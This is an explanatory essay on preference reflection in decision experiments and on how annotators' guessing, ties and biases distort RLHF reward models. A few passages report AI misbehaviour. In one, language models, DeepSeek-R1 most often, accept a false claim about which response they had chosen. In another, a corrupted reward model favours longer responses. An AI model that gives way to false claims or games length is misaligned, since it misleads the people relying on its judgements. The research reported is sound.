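Each option has a 20 per cent chance of paying €30, but A has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and B only a 38 per cent chance. A is better on the chances alone, but if the number is above 80, A pays nothing and you will know that B would have paid €30. Someone who expects to regret this might choose B deliberately. In a 1992 experiment by Loomes and colleagues with prizes of £10 and £3, 42 per cent of people chose the equivalent of B.

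Herweg and colleagues let people revise both their choices and the axioms they accepted. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up accepting the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept the choice and ended up rejecting the axiom. About 70 per cent of the clear cases were intentional. Almost half of the participants could be classified. Of these, 52 per cent had intentionally violated at least one axiom, which is about a quarter of all participants. The exception was the kind of violation in the table, where intentional cases didn't significantly outnumber mistakes.

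The two experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. Herweg and colleagues picked gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules and displayed them so that the reason was easy to see. Nielsen and Rehbeck explained the rules but didn't draw attention to reasons for breaking them. The share of violations that people call mistakes probably depends heavily on which approach a researcher takes, so neither 47 per cent nor 30 per cent is likely to apply to choices in general.

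### Pressure from the experimenter

People might revise their answers because they think the researcher wants them to. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students changed these only 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for inconsistent pairs.

This rules out that students changed their answers whenever someone asked about them, but it doesn't rule out pressure to be consistent. The screen for inconsistent pairs told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. Benjamin and colleagues admit that this word hints at a mistake, and that using the same letters for matching options may have been another hint. The axiom on which students didn't improve is better evidence against pressure, because they saw the same kind of screen for it and kept violating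 it just as often.

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested for pressure by offering people the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose C over A. People accepted these rules only about 11 per cent of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. But when their choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent of cases. People who accept such a rule may be unusually confused or obliging, so we can't simply subtract this figure from the 47 per cent for the real axioms. But it suggests that some of the 47 per cent came from a willingness to follow any rule on the screen.

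The problem was worse in an online version with 500 people. When their choices conflicted with independence, people changed them to fit in 31 per cent of cases, and they changed choices that conflicted with its opposite at the same rate. Nielsen and Rehbeck think that online participants paid less attention, which is plausible, but this version still gives little evidence that people were correcting errors.

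Not mentioning mistakes at all is a better way to remove the pressure. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose from 15 sets of two to four lotteries, five times each and without feedback. People could put off a choice at a small expected cost, so they didn't have to pick when they were unsure.

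By the last round, 57.5 per cent of people made choices that fitted some strict ranking of the lotteries, and 40 per cent made choices that fitted expected utility. Both figures were nearly twice as high as in the first round. So people can become more consistent by facing the same choices again, without anyone explaining a rule or pointing out a conflict.

Participants also became faster, which might mean they had worked out what they wanted, or had settled on a simple rule and stopped thinking. Someone who always takes the lottery with the smallest chance of a low prize could become very consistent while ignoring other things they care about. Dohmen and Gerasimou found that people who learned to be consistent scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who didn't. This fits either explanation, because working out what you want and applying a rule reliably both take some ability.

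Some inconsistencies come from indifference, and reflection need not remove them. When the researchers allowed for ties, about a quarter of people made choices that fit a single ranking across all 75 decisions, and about half of these people were indifferent between at least two of the lotteries. Someone who is indifferent can choose one lottery today and the other tomorrow without making a mistake, and learning to choose the same one every time wouldn't make their answers more accurate.

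### When giving reasons makes answers worse

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found in 1991 that thinking about the reasons for a preference can make people's judgments worse. They asked students to taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with those of trained experts. This is probably because people notice the reasons that are easiest to put into words and adjust their ratings to fit them, even if those reasons had little to do with how much they enjoyed the jam.

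It isn't obvious that you should like the jam that experts like, so in a 1993 experiment Wilson and other colleagues let students choose a poster to take home and asked them a few weeks later how satisfied they were with it. Students who had analysed their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster from those who hadn't, and were less satisfied with it. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether reflection improves satisfaction, though choosing a poster is a much smaller decision than choosing a job.

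Benjamin and colleagues reviewed later research and report that explaining your reasoning tends to help with ordinary maths problems but can hurt when a task depends on feelings or sudden insight. They found only two papers on the effect of writing down reasons before making risky choices. Both used a problem in which people choose differently depending on whether the researcher describes the outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Writing down reasons removed this difference in Miller and Fagley's 1991 experiment and reduced it in all three of Sieck and Yates's 1997 experiments.

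So the same exercise might make your answers more consistent but leave you less satisfied. A choice between a job and a gamble involves both kinds of judgement. Writing things down should help you see that a 0.8 chance of keeping your job is also a 0.2 chance of losing it. It may not help you judge how much you would enjoy working with your new colleagues, since the pay and the commute are easier to write about. Spending a day with them might teach you more.

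### Savage changes his mind

In 1952, at a conference in Paris, Allais tried his problem on Savage over lunch. With the sums people usually quote, the two choices are:

1. $1 million for certain, or a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
2. An 11 per cent chance of $1 million, or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million.

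Savage chose the sure $1 million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. As Weber explains in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each, so Savage's choices violated the independence principle in his own theory.

Savage reconsidered his two choices and described the result in *The Foundations of Statistics*, using sums half as large as those given here. He imagined each choice as a draw from 100 tickets. In each, 89 tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so he ignored them. The other 11 either all paid $1 million, or ten paid $5 million and one paid nothing. He preferred the million, so he kept his first choice and reversed his second. In a passage that Nielsen and Rehbeck quote, he wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he admitted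 that in an important sense preferences can't be in error.

After reflection, Savage's answers were more consistent and he endorsed them, but it is less clear that he had discovered what he preferred all along. If the utility of nothing is 0 and that of $5 million is 1, his first choice implies that $1 million has a utility above 10/11 (about 0.91), and his second implies that it is below 10/11. Expected utility theory rules out making both choices but doesn't determine which one to change. He would have been just as consistent if he had given up the sure million instead.

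The question about the 11 tickets decided the matter for him. But that question, like his first choice, offers a certain million against a gamble, so if the appeal of certainty influenced his first choice, it probably influenced his answer here too. Suppose he had instead started from his second choice and asked whether adding the same 89 tickets to both sides gave him any reason to switch. He might then have kept the gamble and given up the sure million, and he could also have called that correcting an error.

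Allais thought that violating the principle could be reasonable. According to Mongin (2017), Allais suggested that experiments could show whether people's choices were rational, and in the 1970s a few researchers followed this up by asking people why they chose as they did. Mongin recommends that decision theorists revive the approach.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a similar test of Savage's principle in 1974. They gave 29 people versions of Allais's problem, showed each person an argument against the position they had taken, and let them choose again. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read the arguments for both sides before choosing. Benjamin and colleagues call it puzzling that people rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, yet most of them followed the principle in Allais's problem.

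The first experiment was small, and people's choices had no real consequences. A later version paid 147 people according to what they chose. At first, 87 followed the principle and 60 violated it. The 87 then read Allais's argument, and 31 of them switched to his pattern of choices. The 60 read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to following the principle. The number who followed it went from 87 to 86.

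Perhaps each argument helped some people see what they really wanted. But each person read only the argument against their own choices, and many changed their minds whichever argument they read. Anyone who helps people reflect, including a developer whose AI system discusses their preferences with them, could therefore change their answers by choosing which arguments to present.

### Discovery or replacement

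In an online forum debate about a related question, one person claimed that only *stated* preferences can be inconsistent, not preferences themselves. In his view, a ranking that goes in a circle isn't really a ranking, because it has no best outcome. He thought preferences feel inconsistent when you haven't finished weighing the considerations. For example, someone might say that killing is never acceptable, then make an exception when asked about self-defence. He argued that this person has corrected a statement they made without thinking, and that their preferences haven't changed.

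Another person replied that his own preferences violated independence and continuity, and that he still endorsed them after years of thought. The theorem shows what follows if your preferences meet the axioms, but not that they must. He agreed that he could run his preferences through some procedure and get a more consistent set, but didn't see how this showed that he had never had the original ones. If the answer was that he hadn't reflected enough, he wanted to know how much reflection would be enough.

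The self-defence example looks like discovery, because the person would probably have made the same exception if someone had asked about it first. But if we treat every inconsistency that survives reflection merely as a sign that the person needs to reflect more, no evidence could count against the claim. The reply also has a weakness, since someone can think about a choice for years without noticing a mistake. A third person made perhaps the most useful point, which is that the argument about circles shows that *well-defined* preferences are consistent, but one would first have to show that people's preferences are well defined. If people construct some preferences while answering, reflection may be what makes those preferences definite.

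The students in the retirement study described both processes. When Benjamin and colleagues asked why they had changed an answer, the students said in 45.7 per cent of responses that they had made a mistake at first, and in another 38.4 per cent that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both kinds of response as accepting the axiom, because they think deliberation helped these students understand their preferences better. Taken literally, though, the second kind means that the students replaced one preference with another.

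A preference formed on reflection may still be better to act on than the one it replaced. If you think about your mortgage for the first time and end up wanting safer odds, you have a reason for the change, and it would be odd to insist on your earlier answer. But the new answer would be the wrong one for someone measuring what you wanted before the interview, so it is safer to record both.

You can also test a revised answer. Benjamin and colleagues suggest asking people whether they would like to change it *back*, which would show whether they agree to any change someone offers. You could do something similar with the jobs by thinking about a consideration on the other side. Suppose you moved from 0.70 to 0.62 after thinking about the new office, and then you think about the mortgage. If you still say 0.62, you have some reason to trust it. If you go back to 0.70, your answer may depend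 mostly on what you thought about last, and another hour of reflection might not settle it.

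## How errors of self-knowledge enter a reward model

Developers who train AI systems on human judgements seldom give people time to think carefully and make notes. They collect thousands of comparisons between two responses and treat each one as a fact about what someone prefers. If someone guessed, or favoured a response for a reason they didn't notice, the label looks the same as any other. The error then affects the reward model's scores and, through them, the behaviour of the trained system.

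### From comparisons to a trained system

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) describes three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. Developers take a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it further on good examples of the task.
2. The model writes two responses to each prompt, and people choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every response a number.
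3. Developers train the first model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

The third stage uses the reward model in place of people, so it can't correct what people got wrong in the second.

To turn choices into numbers, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the chance that someone prefers A is

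P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the noise curve for choices near an indifference point, with the difference in reward replacing the distance from that point. Equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance of choosing either option, and a difference of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing the option with the higher reward. You can also calculate the difference from people's choices. If 90 per cent choose A, the difference is the natural logarithm of 90/10, or 2.20.

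Developers adjust the reward model until the formula makes the whole collection of labels as probable as possible. They don't calculate a gap for each pair separately, because many pairs get only one label, but what the model learns from one pair carries over to similar ones. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

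### Four reasons for an even split

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 50 choose each. The formula gives the two responses equal reward, but the even split could have at least four different causes.

- Everyone was indifferent. Either response will do.
- Nobody could rank them. A is clearer and B is more complete, and people have no settled way of weighing one against the other.
- Everyone guessed. The responses are about tax law, and people who knew the subject would all have chosen A.
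- Half of them firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B.

A developer would act differently depending on why the rewards are equal, but the rewards alone don't show the reason. If people were guessing, it would help to find people who know tax law. If the population is divided, the system should find out which kind of person it is talking to.

The formula fits several of these explanations equally well. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the standard interpretation is that each annotator (a person who labels the data) always gives the same answer, and the randomness comes from which annotator you pick. On that reading, every split means that annotators disagree with one another. But 50 per cent could also describe one person who is equally likely to give either answer, and the reward model would be the same.

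### What coin flips do to the gap

Guessing also affects pairs where most people do have a preference. Say 90 per cent of people truly prefer A, but 30 per cent of the labels are coin flips. A then gets

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

of the labels. The fitted gap is the logarithm of 78/22, which is 1.27 instead of 2.20. A still comes out ahead, but by little more than half as much.

The size of the gap matters in the third stage. In the standard setup, full training multiplies the original chance of each response by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. If β is 1 and the two responses started out equally likely, the trained model should write A nine times as often as B. With the smaller gap, it should write A only about 3.5 times as often.

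People find some differences harder to judge than others, so the gaps do not all shrink in the same proportion. If they did, developers could compensate by weakening the penalty. Suppose people who checked would prefer an accurate response to an inaccurate one 90 per cent of the time, and a friendly response to a curt one 80 per cent of the time. The true gaps are 2.20 for accuracy and 1.39 for friendliness. People can see friendliness at a glance, but they guess in 30 per cent of the comparisons where the responses differ in accuracy, so the accuracy gap falls to 1.27. If the reward model adds the two qualities together, it scores a friendly, inaccurate response above a curt, accurate one. Direct comparisons between such responses could correct this, but only if people checked the facts.

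### Implied gambles

Rewards also imply indifference points, even though nobody asked the annotators about gambles. If three outcomes get rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the formula for the standard gamble gives the middle one a value of (1 − 0) / (3 − 0), or one third. Because the third stage maximises *expected* reward, it treats the middle outcome as equal to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the best outcome and a two-in-three chance of the worst.

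When a chatbot isn't sure of an answer, the best outcome might be a confident right answer, the next best an admission that it doesn't know, and the worst a confident wrong answer. Ignoring the penalty, training would then favour guessing whenever the chance of being right is above one in three.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a single underlying reward to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In that theorem, however, the numbers come from preferences between lotteries, while in a reward model they come from how often people make the same choice. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 mean that 73 per cent of labels favour the middle outcome over the worst and 88 per cent favour the best over the middle.

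How often people agree can be a poor guide to how much they care. If 99 per cent prefer a response without a spelling mistake, the reward gap between the two responses is 4.6. If only 75 per cent prefer the response with the correct dose of a medicine, because the others didn't check, the gap is 1.1. The reward model would then penalise the spelling mistake about four times as heavily as the wrong dose.

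Errors in the labels move the implied indifference point. Suppose the model learns the three rewards from neighbouring pairs, and 30 per cent of the labels comparing the best outcome with the middle one are coin flips. The gap between those two rewards falls from 2 to 1.19, and the indifference point rises from 0.33 to 0.46. If the coin flips affect the lower pair instead, the indifference point falls to 0.25. The chatbot would become less willing to guess in the first case and more willing in the second, although nobody's preferences had changed.

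### Swapping people's choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how often annotators don't know what they prefer by adapting the choice-blindness experiment, in which people defended photographs they had rejected. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only one response, normally the one they had selected. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected.

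People noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected. Their explanations are more informative than that figure.

| What the explanation did | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response the person had really chosen | 69 |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 42 |
| Was too vague to tell | 71 |

In about a fifth of cases, people clearly adopted a response they had just rejected. In a third, they seem to have had a reason for their original choice and repeated it without noticing that it no longer matched what was on the page. AI models did most of this sorting, and Wu checked it by hand.

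The sample is small. All 18 detections came from 11 people, so the 200 swaps are not independent tests, and Wu's margin of error (86 to 94 per cent) is probably too narrow. More importantly, the website recorded each choice before the swap. Someone can choose carefully and still fail to notice a substitution a few seconds later, so the 91 per cent of swaps that went unnoticed does not measure how many labels people gave at random.

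Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. This is more direct evidence about the quality of the labels, but guessing, near-indifference or different tastes could each explain the low agreement.

### Corrupting the labels

Wu then reversed labels at random to test how the errors would affect a reward model. The dataset contained about 160,000 comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. Wu reversed between 10 and 50 per cent of the labels and trained two reward models on the results, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

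The average gap in reward between preferred and rejected responses fell by half when 16 per cent of labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 33 per cent for the larger. Because a coin flip is right half the time, reversing 16 per cent of labels has the same effect as replacing about a third of them with coin flips. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks the same way as people did, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent. The coin-flip calculation would lead you to expect this, since random errors shrink the gaps but mostly preserve the order, which is all that accuracy depends on.

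Developers who check only accuracy could therefore miss the problem. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, let the damaged reward models pick the best, and scored their picks with the undamaged one. With half the labels reversed, which leaves no information in them, the picks were no better than random. The damaged model's own score for its pick still rose as it had more responses to choose from. Random scores would also rise this way, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. The model's scores weren't quite random, though, because it tended to rate longer responses higher.

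The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30 per cent of pairs with the largest gaps or the 30 per cent with the smallest. Errors on the large-gap pairs left most of the signal intact, and the smaller model changed its ranking of 23 per cent of the test pairs. Errors on the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and the same model changed its ranking of 40 per cent.

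Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. Each label moves the scores in proportion to how surprising it is, measured as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. This value is only 0.05 for a correct label on a pair with a score gap of 3, but 0.5 for a label on a pair with almost no gap. Once the model has learned the obvious differences, it learns most of the rest from close pairs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the value for a *wrong* label on an obvious pair would be 0.95. Perhaps correct labels on many other pairs with the same obvious difference outweigh the error, while little else in the data corrects a mistake about a subtle difference.

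The result is worrying because people are presumably least sure of their preferences on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas people who can't tell which response they prefer would guess, and about half their guesses would be right. Real errors on close pairs should therefore do less harm, unless something biases the guesses in one direction.

Replacing people with AI judges may not help. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time when they had access to their earlier reasoning. When the models had stated only their choice, without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. One of the four, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting it 1.5 per cent of the time to 51.7 per cent.

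### Annotators who contradict themselves

Developers can also find unreliable labels by asking the same person twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose four checks in *Position*: repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the items, and asking related questions that should get similar answers. They suggest that people whose answers change when a question is repeated may have no opinion, which survey researchers call a *non-attitude*, and that people whose answers change with the wording may be constructing an opinion from it. None of the checks would catch two annotators who consistently understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as comforting.

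Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases where someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the figures don't measure how common either problem is.

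The second check used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. The two requests in each of three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. A person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for a way around a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

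Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether this affects group decisions. They gave each person an inconsistency score, calculated by dividing how much the person's ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm, by how much they varied within random groups of requests. They then drew five people at a time and counted a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

They report that removing the inconsistent half of the raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Their appendix suggests the figure is 11.3 per cent, since using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts. The reported figure seems to include another 11 flips from using only the less consistent half, which would bring the total to 28, or 18.7 per cent.

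Even 11.3 per cent may overstate the effect for ordinary data. Li and colleagues chose borderline requests, with 64 per cent of their target sample in the middle of the scale, where a few votes can change the majority verdict. Removing a random half of the raters would probably change some verdicts too, and one would have to subtract those from the 11.3 per cent.

More fundamentally, the inconsistency score may count careful judgement as inconsistency. Li and colleagues wrote requests that ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, so requests on the same topic should often get different ratings. Someone who reads each one carefully may give more varied ratings within a topic than someone who rates anything about self-harm as dangerous. This could also help explain why the inconsistent half of annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read that difference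 as a bias towards permissiveness, but the consistent half might be too strict. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

### When averaging cancels the errors

Random errors in labels can average out. This is an important case, but many researchers would go further and reply that individual errors don't matter in general, an objection that Ghafouri and colleagues discuss. If 90 per cent of people prefer A and 30 per cent of labels are coin flips, a single label favours A 78 per cent of the time, the majority of five labels 93 per cent, and the majority of fifteen more than 99 per cent. A reward model can average out random errors in a similar way with one label per pair, because it learns from many similar pairs.

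But averaging recovers only the order of the responses, not the size of the gap between them. With a million labels, A's share would settle at 78 per cent, and the fitted gap would still be 1.27. You can recover the 90 per cent only if you know how often people guess, by calculating (0.78 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 0.9.

Repeated questions can supply that number. Someone with a definite preference who guesses 30 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer twice 74.5 per cent of the time. If people disagreed with each other but nobody guessed, everyone would repeat their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't answer from memory. They estimate that repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project.

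Averaging makes things worse when people err in the same direction. Suppose half of all labels go to the longer response, B, and 90 per cent of the rest go to A, the better one. A then gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent of the labels, and collecting more labels makes the wrong winner more certain. Developers can prevent some shared errors. If people favour the response on the right, as shoppers favoured the right-most stockings, showing each response on a random side makes this bias cancel out. Developers can't randomise length this way because it is part of the response.

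If people construct their preferences from the question, everyone who sees the same question may construct them in the same way. In the 1979 study of causes of death, for example, the two groups' averages would still have differed if more people had answered each question.

### Ties and "cannot compare"

Developers could learn more from each comparison by letting people say that neither response is better. Some don't offer this option, and others offer it but discard those answers.

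*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons built by Nvidia. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses on a six-point scale from "much better" to "much worse", with no option for a tie. If any annotator said that neither response was valid, the researchers removed the pair. They kept the three closest judgements for each remaining pair, excluded pairs where even these disagreed strongly, and didn't train reward models on pairs whose average rounded to zero. The resulting labels agree very well with each other, partly because of this filtering. A reward model trained on them still has to score the kinds of response on which people were divided or unsure.

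Annotators from one contractor mostly gave strong judgements, while those from another mostly gave hedged ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its staff to be decisive, though the second group's prompts may also have been easier. If training explains the difference, a contractor's instructions changed how strong people's preferences appeared.

The MultiPref dataset does record ties, which make up 26.32 per cent of its annotations, but *ResponseRank* (2025) ignores them in both training and testing. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side but drops any pair whose votes are split equally.

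These choices distort the gap in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues use a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with ties, in which the chance that someone calls A better is

P(A better) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

and θ is 1 if people never report ties and larger if they often do. They prove that if people who see a tie have to choose and do so at random, the fitted gap is always too small, though it never changes sign. Counting half a vote each way has the same effect on average. Discarding ties makes the gap too large, because it removes the people who saw little difference. The table shows both effects when θ is 5.

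| True gap | People who see a tie | Fitted gap if they pick at random | Fitted gap if developers discard ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 2.20 | 34% | 1.45 | 3.39 |

How much this matters in practice is unclear. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, reports that the ordinary formula often produces sizeable reward gaps between tied items, while the version with ties keeps those gaps near zero. But *RENEW* (2026), on models that predict how an environment will change, found only small and inconsistent differences between excluding ties and labelling them 0.5. Liu and colleagues got better results by including ties, but their tie labels came from language models because few human datasets had any. AI judges may be a poor source of ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 reported a tie for only 4.25 per cent of single-turn queries.

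A draw doesn't always mean that the voter is indifferent. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied websites where users compare two anonymous chatbots, and where 30 to 40 per cent of votes are draws. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely when the question was very easy or had an objective answer, but hardly more likely when the two chatbots had similar overall ratings. Leaving draws out of the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 1 to 3 per cent. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found more draws between closely matched chatbots, with a median of 21.1 per cent against 11.4 per cent overall, but it measured closeness by the votes between those two chatbots, not by their ratings. Either way, a draw on an easy question shows that both chatbots could answer it, not that people would be indifferent between them on a hard one.

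An option to say "I can't compare these" is even rarer. Drago and colleagues note that developers commonly discard pairs that annotators can't compare, as though the annotators had been irrational. They propose keeping four possible answers: A is better, B is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Their model gives each response several rewards, for example one for speed and one for safety, and makes "incomparable" more likely the more strongly these rewards favor different responses.

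Suppose one driving plan beats another by 3 on speed and loses by 3 on safety. If you add the rewards, the plans are equal, just like two plans that match on both. With one plausible choice of settings, Drago and colleagues' model predicts that people will call the conflicting plans incomparable 94 per cent of the time, while their most common answer for the matching plans will be "equally good". The developer must choose the number of rewards in advance, and fitting the model is harder because the usual guarantee of finding the best solution no longer holds. The model also requires annotators who can tell "equally good" from "I can't compare them". Most of Nielsen and Rigotti's participants seemed able to do this with gambles, but they were comparing sums of money, not plans that trade speed against safety.

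## How an AI can learn from people who are unsure what they want

Letting people say they can't compare two options records their uncertainty, but an AI system acting for them still has to decide what to do. Developers and researchers have proposed several ways for a system to learn from someone who is unsure, each relying on a different kind of self-knowledge.

| What the system learns from | What the person has to know |
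|---|---|
| Written instructions | What they want in general, and how to put it into words |
| Choices | Which option they want when they see it |
| Choices, corrected for mistakes | Less, but the developer has to know which mistakes people make |
| Requests from someone who is still learning | How good an option was, once they have tried it |
| A conversation that helps them reflect | Whether a description of what they want is right, once they hear it |

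### Choices or instructions

Suppose you ask an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and it buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. You would have ruled this out if you had thought of it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment on whether people communicate their preferences better through instructions or through choices.

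In the experiment, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose between similar lotteries for them, and they could refer back to their own choices as they wrote. The agent's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. Afterward, they made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave the language model Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and counted how many of the new choices it predicted.

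| What the model had to go on | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between 71 and 74 per cent is less than half a choice out of 13, but it is large relative to the gains over knowing nothing, which were 6 points for the instructions and 9 for the choices. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they were hard or tested for patterns like Allais's. Easy choices helped less, probably because most people make them the same way. A standard economic formula fitted to the same 13 choices predicted 75 per cent, so the language model did no better with them than a much simpler method.

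The test favours choices in one respect, because it measures success by further choices. Someone might write that the agent should always take the lottery with the higher average payoff, then break this rule when tempted by a guaranteed prize. The experiment would count their instructions as wrong, though they might still want the agent to follow the rule. For each additional Allais-type pattern in a person's first choices, predictions from instructions became 4.1 points less accurate, while predictions from choices became only 2.6 points less accurate. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more of these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Some of them may instead have been making mistakes that they sensibly left out of their instructions.

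### Knowing and putting into words

The instructions that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices themselves, so a text can capture nearly everything useful in 13 choices. Ellis and Huang conclude that people's own instructions did worse because people have difficulty putting what they want into words. But Claude had only the 13 choices to summarise. People could have failed to write the same summary because they knew the pattern and couldn't express it, or because they had never noticed it.

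The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, though other evidence suggests that finding the words is at least part of the problem. The people Morris and colleagues studied were fairly accurate, but they had a list of features to rate. Writing a description from scratch is harder, because you also have to decide what to mention. Effort may matter too, since people wrote 239 characters on average and Claude wrote 1,546. One could test this by showing people several AI-written descriptions and asking which one fits them. Those who recognised their own would have known more than they wrote, or at least been able to see it once someone else put it into words.

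A language model may also lack the skill to write a useful description. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 71 per cent of its predictions were correct using the instructions it wrote, no better than with people's own instructions. Using Claude's instructions raised this to 74 per cent.

Choices worked better for 46 per cent of people and instructions for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. People also had to pick which of the two an agent should use. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent of about 195 people picked the better one, which isn't significantly more than half. The true figure could be anywhere from 49 to 63 per cent, so people may have had a little insight into which worked better. Most picked the one they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

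A developer could give the agent both the user's instructions and a record of their past choices, but the agent would then need a way to settle conflicts between them. When the two sources led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. So the choice of model partly determines whether an agent does what you said or what you usually do.

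Attitudes to risk are a particular problem because people seldom think to mention them. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a popular restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table at the popular one, but Nate takes the risk and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant given only the odds and how much they value each dinner would choose the same restaurant for both.

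Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design such an assistant. It can act as a proxy, copying its user's attitude to risk, or as a tool, with an attitude to risk that the developer sets or tightly limits. The tool requires less self-knowledge from Kate, but it may send her to queue outside a restaurant when she would never have taken that risk herself.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

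People's choices are a poor guide to what they want if they often choose badly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to allow for this by modelling the mistakes. In their main example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. A system that assumed her choice matched her preferences would conclude that she prefers donuts.

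Their alternative explanation is that Alice gives too much weight to whatever is close. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and the donuts 6, and she divides each value by one plus the number of minutes until she gets there. At home, the donut shop is three minutes away and the café four, so the donuts count as 6/4 = 1.5 and the café as 10/5 = 2, and she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts count as 6 and the café, a minute further on, as 10/2 = 5, so she goes in.

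Someone with the same tastes who foresaw this might take a longer route that avoids the donut shop. If that route took five minutes, the café would count as 10/6, or about 1.67, which is still more than 1.5. So a detour that looks pointless can be good evidence of what someone wants.

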